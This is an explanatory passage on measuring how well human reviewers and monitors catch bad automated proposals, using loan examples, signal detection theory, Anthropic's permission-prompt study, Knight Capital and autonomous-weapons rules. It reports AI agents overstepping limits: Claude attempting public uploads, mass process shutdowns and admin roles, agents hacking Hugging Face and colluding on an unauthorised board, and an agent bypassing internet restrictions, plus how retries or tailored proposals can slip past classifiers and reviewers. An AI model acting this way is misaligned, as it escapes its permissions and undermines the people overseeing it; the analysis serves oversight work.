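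A reviewer can meet the legal tests and still be useless. Suppose the employer pays for the 100 hours. The recruiter reads every application for ten minutes, has the training and authority the ICO expects, and writes a note about each decision, but she agrees with the tool every time it wrongly rejects someone. She would probably pass under both the guidelines on Article 22 and the ICO's criteria. The ICO does say that a review should have an "actual impact on the outcome", but it explains this in terms of when the review happens and whether the reviewer can change the result. It does not say how often results should change.

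The objection is correct, but there are good reasons for the law to work this way. A rejected applicant needs to know whether someone considered *her* case, and a court can answer that by examining one decision. Measuring how well a reviewer catches mistakes requires many cases with known right answers, and in hiring nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. The EDPS's definition avoids the objection by requiring better decisions, but if a tool made no mistakes, even the most careful reviewer's work would not count as meaningful, because she could not improve the tool's decisions.

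Procedural tests can also encourage paperwork. A recruiter could write a plausible sentence about each of the 400 red applicants without saving any of them from rejection, and the employer's records would still look excellent. Phiri's proposal to record what the reviewer saw would make such records harder to fake, but a reviewer can leave the right information on her screen unread.

For grading, the tests are much better at identifying nominal approval than at ruling it out. A recruiter with three seconds per application cannot catch a mistake that takes a minute to find, so a grader can mark her approval as nominal without an experiment. If she has enough time, information and authority, the grader knows only that she could stop a bad decision. To find out whether she does, the grader has to measure her catch rate, the share of bad proposals she stops.

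## Measuring whether reviewers catch bad proposals

The override rate, the share of all proposals that reviewers reject or change, can't replace a catch rate because it doesn't show whether they overrode the bad ones. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposed loans are bad. A loan officer who rejects exactly those 30 has an override rate of 3%. An officer who rejects 30 loans at random has the same override rate but catches, on average, about one of the bad loans.

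The reason is that an override rate mixes two kinds of rejection. If *p* is the share of proposals that are bad, *C* the share of bad proposals that the officer rejects and *F* the share of good proposals that she rejects, then

override rate = *p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F*.

With *p* at 3% and an override rate of 3%, *C* could be anything from 0 to 100%. A very low override rate can still show that reviewers miss many bad proposals, as it did for the prison scores in Catalonia, but only if the grader knows roughly how many proposals are bad.

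### Catches and false alarms

*C* is the catch rate and *F* is the *false-alarm rate*. Both come from *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that human oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, and that the theory can help explain why they do or don't. The theory separates how well a reviewer can tell bad proposals from good ones (her *sensitivity*) from how readily she rejects when in doubt (her *response bias*).

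The usual formulas rely on a function *z*, which turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is

*d′* = *z*(*C*) − *z*(*F*).

A reviewer who rejects at random has a *d′* of 0, because she rejects good and bad proposals at the same rate. The most common measure of response bias is the *criterion*, *c* = −[*z*(*C*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2, which is higher for reviewers who need more evidence before they reject.

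| Loan officer | Bad loans caught (of 30) | Good loans rejected (of 970) | Override rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 3% | Too high to calculate |
| Rejects at random | 1 | 29 | 3% | 0 |
| Hesitant | 15 | 10 | 2.5% | 2.3 |
| Confused | 15 | 291 | 31% | 0.5 |

The confused officer has by far the highest override rate, so she would look like the bank's most vigilant reviewer. She and the hesitant officer both catch half of the bad loans, but they need different help. The hesitant officer can usually tell which loans are bad but lets many through anyway, perhaps because each refusal means an argument with a manager. The confused officer can't tell, so she needs better information, more time or training.

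*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that the criterion moves with the consequences of each kind of mistake. An organisation can therefore shift it without meaning to. *Bias in the Loop*, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, found that people reviewing AI suggestions accepted more mistakes when correcting one took extra effort. The reviewers' existing attitudes to AI were the best predictor of how well they detected errors.

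A high catch rate can also come from rejecting nearly everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, describes a catch rate of 99% alongside a false-alarm rate of 58%. That gives a *d′* of about 2.1, the same as for a reviewer who catches 80% of bad proposals and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, so the two are equally good at telling good proposals from bad ones. But a bank could not keep an officer who refused more than half of its good customers. A grader should therefore never accept a catch rate without the false-alarm rate.

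### One dangerous command

Anthropic published the largest test of this kind for AI agents in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), as it made automated approval the default in its programming agent. Until then, the agent had by default asked users before running commands on their computers, and users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users were reading the requests.

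To find out which, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

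Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its classifier, software that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
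|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The right-hand cells show how well people backed up the classifier. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people too, and using both checks would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. These testers saw the dangerous command among many routine ones, and a person who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better.

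The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the dangerous command was random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

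Users reject 3% of ordinary prompts. If nearly all of those prompts are safe, 3% is roughly the false-alarm rate, and a catch rate of 13.6% gives a *d′* of about 0.8, meaning the testers could tell bad proposals from safe ones, but only weakly. At the 5% catch rate late in a session, *d′* falls to about 0.2, close to random refusal. The comparison is rough because the 3% comes from different people doing real work.

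With 1,053 testers, the margin of error is small (the true rate is probably between about 12% and 16%), so the more serious doubts are about whether the study resembles real work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed, which may have made them careless. Each tester saw only one planted command, which is enough to estimate a rate for the group but reveals almost nothing about any one person. A vendor ran the sessions, but Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that performed best in it. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this experiment, even though a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

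Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. The difference is in the same direction, but users chose their own settings, so it may partly reflect who chose which one. An AI model also graded the harm.

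In a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison accepts that the classifier works better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Outside testers commissioned by Anthropic also got some harmful actions past the classifier, even after the company had strengthened it.

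A grader can conclude from the study, independently of the classifier, that an approval step can stop very little if it looks the same for every action and people see it dozens of times a day, even when those people are professionals and the bad proposal is blatant.

### What people are asked to approve

Users of the same programming agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual commands. Neither figure is a catch rate, since users may reject a sound plan because they want something else, and plans may contain more mistakes than single commands. But a gap this wide suggests that people who click through commands can review a proposal when it is worth reading.

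Users can compare an agent's plan with what they wanted, but a command often hides its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

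Anthropic's figures show people avoiding prompts in the same way. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the agent's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners, warns against treating this as a sign of trust. It suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep a project moving. It also recommends that prompts show whether the user could undo the action.

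Approving plans makes grading harder, though. If a loan officer approves a plan to lend up to $5,000 each to 200 applicants and the software then picks the applicants, she has reviewed the plan but none of the loans. The plan should be graded as approved use and the loans as unreviewed action. Her catch rate on plans doesn't show whether anyone would notice a bad loan.

A smaller experiment suggests that the catch rate depends heavily on the setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these exceeded the user's request, for example by reading private information the task did not need. One group approved or refused every action and caught 60% of the overreaching ones, letting through 96 of 238. Its catch rate was more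 than four times that of Anthropic's testers.

Several differences could explain the gap. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones. Yan's participants also made only 18 decisions, read descriptions in plain language and had practised on examples beforehand. The experiments don't contradict each other, and neither figure is a general rate at which people catch bad proposals. A bank that tests its loan officers with a short list in which a third of the loans are bad will probably overestimate how well they catch bad loans in their normal work.

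Yan also tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, but stopped only 40% of the overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them one at a time. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, they approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. A policy that requires asking a person can therefore look strict but depend entirely on how that person answers.

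### Seconds per decision

Many organisations have never tested their reviewers, but their software usually records when each decision was made, so they can estimate how long reviews take. Review time is weaker evidence than a catch rate because a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a file and still miss the problem. But a very short time can rule out a real review, as it did for the recruiter with three seconds per application. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists too little time among the reasons people miss signs of a problem.

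In 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal documents and interviews with former staff, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, about 3,000 every working day.

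Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment of routine claims, and that the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect", but it declined to explain further. The company also said that these reviews happen after treatment, so they determine who pays and do not deny anyone care.

Cigna disputes what its doctors did, but if the figure of 1.2 seconds is right, they cannot have opened the patients' files, whatever the policy required. This holds even though the algorithm was a simple matching rule rather than an advanced AI system. Appeals would have revealed few of the mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. ProPublica describes one patient who did, a doctor whose blood test Cigna had refused to cover. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

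Reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza are much harder to assess. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for assassination. According to Longreads (2024), quoting the article, one source said that staff usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system made errors in about 10% of cases. If so, the check could catch an error only when the system had marked a woman. The Guardian's *The Machine Did It Coldly* quotes an officer who also cited 20 seconds per target and claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Both reports rest on the same journalist's interviews with six intelligence officers, so the Guardian's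 does not independently confirm the first.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, that the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, compares the two accounts and finds them partly consistent. This is possible because the military describes its rules, while the officers describe what they did under them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems.

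A grader with such access would want the time for every decision, because an average can mislead. Suppose a loan officer spends 3 seconds on nine files out of ten and leaves the tenth open for ten minutes while she takes a break. Her average is just over a minute, which looks reasonable. The share of decisions made in less time than an expert needs to read the file is much harder to distort. If an expert needs 40 seconds, this officer made 90% of her decisions too fast to have read the file. For bulk approvals, the grader should divide the time by the number of cases in the batch.

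### Planting errors

Airports have tested baggage screeners with fake threats for decades. In a method called *threat image projection*, the X-ray machine's software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, she sees a message that the item was a test. If she lets it pass, the software notifies her and records the miss. Supervisors can measure the catch rate during ordinary shifts, and screeners get practice spotting threats they would otherwise almost never see.

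Duolingo did something similar with the proctors of its online English test, who receive AI alerts about candidates who may be copying text from elsewhere. According to ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026), these trained proctors accepted half of the false alerts that the company had planted, although they had scored 90% for accuracy on its calibration measures. Duolingo then changed the screen and told them to treat each alert as preliminary until the video supported it. The share of false alerts that they rejected rose from 50% to 71%. This is an improvement only if they still accepted the genuine alerts, so a test like this has to track responses to both kinds.

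A bank could run its own test like this:

1. Write down what counts as a bad proposal, and copy mistakes that the software has really made. For unfair proposals, choose the standard of fairness beforehand. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody can score a reviewer on unfairness without one.
2. Ask two experienced officers with plenty of time to look for each mistake, using only what reviewers can see. Drop any that neither of them finds, since those test the screen rather than the reviewer.
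3. Make sure that approving a planted loan does nothing, for example by using invented applicants whose payments the bank's system holds back.
4. Insert the planted loans at random times, including late in a shift, and keep them rare.
5. Record each decision, how long it took and the reason given. *Beyond Accuracy* counts a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer names the rule that the proposal actually broke, which separates real catches from lucky ones.
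6. Have experts re-examine a random sample of the ordinary loans that officers rejected. If officers reject 4% of loans and half of those turn out to be good, the false-alarm rate is about 2%.
7. Repeat the test after a new model, a new screen or a large change in workload.

The last step matters because better software may leave mistakes that are harder to see. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (2026) measured how well people notice when face-recognition software has wrongly matched two faces. Their success varied with the algorithm and with how strictly its operators had set it. A catch rate that a bank measured on last year's loan model may therefore be wrong for this year's.

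The bank should tell officers that it plants errors, but not when. This may make them more careful, which is a benefit if the testing is permanent, but would make a week-long test overstate how many errors they normally catch. Punishing individual officers for missing errors would probably encourage them to reject good loans to be safe.

### How many errors to plant

The number of planted errors determines how precise the answer is. For a rough margin of error *m*, the grader needs about

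*n* = 1.96² × *C* × (1 − *C*) / *m²*

planted errors, where *C* is the catch rate she expects and 1.96 sets the usual 95% confidence. If she has no idea what to expect, she should use 50%, which gives the largest answer. A margin of 10 percentage points then takes 96 planted errors, and a margin of 5 points takes 384.

Once you have the results, the *Wilson interval* is a better way to state the margin of error because it remains reliable for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it for the catch rates and false-alarm rates of people trying to spot AI in conversation. The table shows the interval when reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors.

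| Planted | Caught | Plausible range for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

Ten planted errors are too few to distinguish an officer who catches half of the bad loans from one who catches nearly all of them. About a hundred is a reasonable minimum for a stream. Even if officers catch all of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could be as low as 93%.

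These ranges assume that the results for each planted error are independent, which isn't true if the same officer sees several. Suppose 20 officers see five each. If some officers catch everything and others nothing, the bank learns no more from the 100 results than from one result per officer. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*, where *k* is the number of planted errors per officer and *ρ* measures how alike one officer's results are, from 0 to 1. With *k* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.2 the divisor is 1.8, so 100 planted errors are worth about 56, and the range is close to the one for 50. Anthropic avoided the problem by showing each tester only one dangerous command.

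It is easy to plant enough bad proposals in a busy stream to measure the catch rate. If 20 officers each handle 500 loans a day, one planted loan per officer per day gives 100 in a working week, and only one loan in 500 is fake. A desk that makes ten large corporate loans a month can't do this, because a hundred planted loans would far outnumber the real ones. The grader can instead ask outside experts to re-examine all of the desk's past decisions, and should record the catch rate as unknown if they find too few bad proposals to estimate it.

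### What planted errors miss

Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. Re-examining loans that officers approved can reveal other kinds, but it is slow. Suppose 300 of 10,000 proposed loans are bad and officers catch 80% of them. The 60 they miss make up about 0.6% of the approved loans, so experts would have to re-examine about 1,000 files to find six. Planting errors avoids this search because the bad proposals are known in advance. A grader can therefore measure mostly with planted errors and re-examine a small sample of approved loans to look for kinds of mistake that the planted errors left out.

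Planted errors also provide an estimate of the harm. In the same example, if reviewers caught 80 of 100 planted errors, an estimated 40 to 87 of the 300 bad loans would get through. This holds only if the planted loans are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier to spot, the estimate will be too low.

Proposals meant to deceive are a harder problem. A fraudster who learns which loans officers rarely question, or an AI system trying to get a particular proposal accepted, would choose the kind that reviewers miss, so the average catch rate would greatly overstate how often officers catch these proposals. The bank can test for this by having a separate team design proposals to get past its officers and reporting the catch rate for those proposals separately. That rate would still depend on how inventive the team was.

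## Grading action that no one reviews

When software acts without prior review, there is no reviewer whose catch rate a grader could measure. Protection then depends on someone noticing a mistake and stopping the software before it makes many more. Organisations differ greatly in how well they can do this, so "unreviewed action" is too coarse a grade by itself.

### Three degrees of unreviewed action

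The bank's small-loan software could run under any of three arrangements, and each would count as unreviewed action:

- *Watched action:* an officer follows the loans on a screen as the software grants them, and she can pause it at any moment.
- *Logged action:* nobody watches, but the software records every loan and staff go through the list the next morning.
- *Off-switch only:* the bank can shut the software down, but nobody has the job of looking for a reason to.

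If the software begins lending to people who can't repay, the bank might lose a few loans under the first arrangement and a day's loans under the second. Under the third, it keeps losing money until a customer complains or the monthly accounts look odd. Even a complete log belongs in the same grade as an off-switch if nobody reads it.

### The Pentagon's categories

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, contains the best-known official categories of this kind. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises. A loan stream is likewise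 still unreviewed when someone watches it.

| Directive category | What the operator does | Nearest grade here | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets | Approved use | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can intervene | Watched action | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon | Logged action or off-switch only | Yes, except for some non-lethal uses |

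In the Department of Defense's "senior review," three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces field it. An operator-supervised weapon is exempt only if it has a narrow purpose, such as protecting a base or a crewed ship from a fast or massed attack, and fires at equipment rather than people.

The Directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

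Semi-autonomous and autonomous action can also be hard to tell apart. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected. The same problem arises when a loan officer approves a lending plan but not the individual loans.

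A weapon can also be capable of more autonomy than its users allow. Anduril, an American arms maker, markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack. Under the Directive, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the senior review even if troops plan to use only the semi-autonomous mode. A grader could likewise note any automatic setting that a bank has bought but switched off.

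The Directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities or anything that is not a weapon. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days, so a grader should check whether a newer text has replaced the 2023 one.

### Stopping time against harm time

An operator who can intervene is of little use if the damage is over before she does. A grader can test this by comparing two lengths of time. The *stopping time* is how long people need to halt a faulty system:

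stopping time = time to notice + time to decide + time to halt.

The *harm time* is how long the faulty system needs to do more damage than the organisation can accept:

harm time = largest acceptable loss / loss per hour while the fault lasts.

The stream deserves the grade "watched" only if the stopping time is shorter than the harm time.

Suppose the bank's software lends $1.8 million a day around the clock, or $75,000 an hour, and a fault makes it lend to people who will never repay. The bank can accept a loss of $300,000, so the harm time is four hours. If an officer checks the screen every hour and needs half an hour to confirm the fault and stop the lending, the stopping time is at most an hour and a half, and the bank loses up to $112,500. If staff only read the list each morning, a fault that starts just after they finish can run for a day and cost $1.8 million.

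The calculation has to use the system's speed when it is broken, which may be much higher than normal. If the fault also makes the software lend ten times as fast, the harm time falls to 24 minutes and an hourly check is too infrequent. The bank could fix this by having the payment system cap payments at $200,000 an hour, whatever the loan software requests. It would then lose at most $300,000 during the officer's hour and a half.

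Queued actions lengthen the time to halt. Shajari describes a trading agent that queues an order under one limit. New evidence then lowers the limit, but the program that empties the queue treats the order as approved and submits it. Shajari proposes checking permission again when the order takes effect. Without this check, a bank that switches off its loan software at noon may still pay out every loan still in the queue.

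A drill is the surest way to find the stopping time. The bank can feed a made-up fault to the monitoring screens without warning the people on shift and time how long they take to stop a test copy of the software. Unlike planted errors, a drill also measures how fast people react.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, acted without review, though it did not use AI. The router's failure on 1 August 2012 is one of the best-documented cases of an unreviewed system running out of control. The main account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator.

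In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had also moved the code that signaled to this function that an order was complete, without retesting the function.

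When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began filling 212 customer orders without recording that it had filled them. In about 45 minutes the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The trades left Knight owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. Knight lost more than $460 million, somewhat above the often-quoted $440 million.

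Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. That rate is only a rough guide, because the final loss depended on how the firm got rid of the shares. But if Knight could have accepted a loss of $10 million, its harm time was about one minute.

Knight took so much longer to stop because every step went badly. Starting at 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw unwanted shares piling up in one account, but their monitoring screen gave no alarms, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

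Knight's staff then struggled to decide what to do, because the account held shares from several sources and they couldn't quickly tell which system was responsible. Knight had no procedure for halting the router and none to guide staff through a serious incident. According to SiliconANGLE (2013), staff worked on the fault while the router was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This could not have fixed the fault, which was on the eighth server.

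On the test above, the trading by Knight's router was off-switch only, and Knight was slow to find even the off-switch. A grader who visited in July 2012 might have called it watched action, because senior people were watching a screen. An automatic limit would have helped far more than a better screen. The account had a $2 million limit, which the router would have passed within the first second at its average pace, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight did have an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one of its trading groups.

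Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $12 million penalty. According to an SEC press release (2013), Knight had mostly used its own reviews to list its existing controls and confirm that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a blog post by an engineer, warns that the order cannot serve as a post-mortem. The order establishes which controls Knight lacked, which was the regulator's concern, but it explains much less about why competent people acted as they did that morning. That is a good reason to trust its figures more than its account of the staff.

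### How supervision moves as trust grows

Knight's arrangement was fixed, but users of AI agents often change theirs as they gain experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study measured this change in Claude Code, where users could at the time either approve each action or let the agent run without asking.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which users approved everything automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
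| Turns that users interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, and the longest ones became slightly shorter again after mid-January.

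Anthropic interprets the first two rows as a change in the kind of supervision rather than a loss of it. People who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, while those who let the agent run step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, and giving up step-by-step approval loses less than it seems, since Anthropic's later experiment found that people approve most dangerous commands anyway. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

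The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favorably, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They still leave about 91 of every 100 turns uninterrupted. An interruption rate, like an override rate, doesn't show whether people stopped the harmful actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users also interrupted because they had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic doesn't list preventing harm among the common reasons.

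The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. These users are also an unusual group. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. The figures also don't show that the users who stopped approving actions were the ones who interrupted more.

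The evidence better supports the less flattering interpretation. The figures show that people check later and less often, but not whether they check better. An experiment could settle this by inserting a harmless but obviously wrong action midway through a long run and recording whether and how soon the user interrupts. Software is also a favourable case, as Anthropic acknowledges, because programmers can test the result. A lender, by contrast, finds out much later whether a loan was sound.

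Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This probably prevents some mistakes, but a grader shouldn't count it as supervision, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may not realize it should ask.

Users also have less chance to interrupt when they run several agents together. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro says he runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. One of his agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for the morning. The proposals count as approved use, but the seven hours of experiments that led to them were at best logged action.

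### When the vendor changes the default

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans began in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen another mode. In auto mode, a classifier, not a person, checks each action. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, extending it well beyond programming. Enterprise customers are to get an email before their default changes.

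Whether auto mode reduces supervision depends on what the user did before. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off, and auto mode adds a check for those users. It removes one for the minority who read each request carefully. Vorwerck reports that the agent now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

The classifier stops the actions it recognises as dangerous before they take effect, so their stopping time is zero. Stopping the actions it misses depends on whether the user is watching, and the change makes the user less likely to watch.

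After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for approval each time. The limit of three matters because each retry could get past the classifier. If the classifier missed 11% of dangerous actions, an agent that made three independent dangerous attempts would have about a 30% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are seldom independent, and the second route is often safe, but a system with unlimited retries would be much weaker than you would expect from its block rate.

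Some users keep human approval for the work that worries them. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto goes back to checking each step when the agent touches live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health set it to ask before messaging other people. These customers are in effect running two decision streams with the same agent, only one of which needs human approval. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

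An auditor's grade of approved use for a team's use of Claude Code could have been correct in July and wrong by September without anyone at the company making a decision. The record sheet should therefore state whether the organisation has fixed the setting itself or accepts the vendor's default. If it accepts the default, a change by the vendor is a reason to grade again.

### Permission does not limit reach

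An agent whose accounts and network connections allow more than the policy does may go further than anyone intended, even in pursuing an ordinary task. Anthropic gives three examples from its own offices:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- In a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 computing units and delete jobs that were training AI models on hundreds of chips.
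- Asked to set up read-only access to billing records, Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

The classifier blocked all three. In each case Claude had a legitimate task, and only the check on that particular action prevented the damage.

In other cases in 2026, nothing stopped the agents in time. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

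OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) allows a rough comparison of stopping time and harm time. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, then moved to contain them. The harm took three days, while the response took nine. The messages were kept, but this did not replace reading them, which would have taken one person about 194 hours at ten seconds each, or nearly five working weeks.

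Anthropic had a similar failure. At the end of July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

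These cases don't show how often an ordinary office agent would do such things. The Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test, so attacking computers was their task, and the failure was that the test environment did not contain them. But nobody had given any of these agents permission to act on the outside systems, so a grader who listed only their permissions would have recorded no outside reach.

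When an organisation describes an environment as isolated, a grader should ask for evidence that someone has tried to get out of it and failed. Test and training environments need their own entries, even if the organisation regards them as separate from its real work. The record should also name whoever outside the organisation would be harmed first and explain how they could reach someone with the authority to stop the system, since Hugging Face made the attack public four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

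## Combining the evidence into one grade, with a worked example

A company with three decision streams has three record sheets, but a board or regulator will usually want a single figure. To produce one, a grader has to decide how much authority to credit to software whose proposals people must approve. Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate is a good starting point because it gives the probability that the subordinate, rather than the boss, effectively makes the decision.

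### The chance that the subordinate decides

As before, the boss learns the facts with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*; each otherwise learns nothing. The model also assumes that all the possible projects look alike at first, that doing nothing is worth zero to both, and that at least one project is so bad that neither would choose a project without knowing the facts.

There are three possible outcomes:

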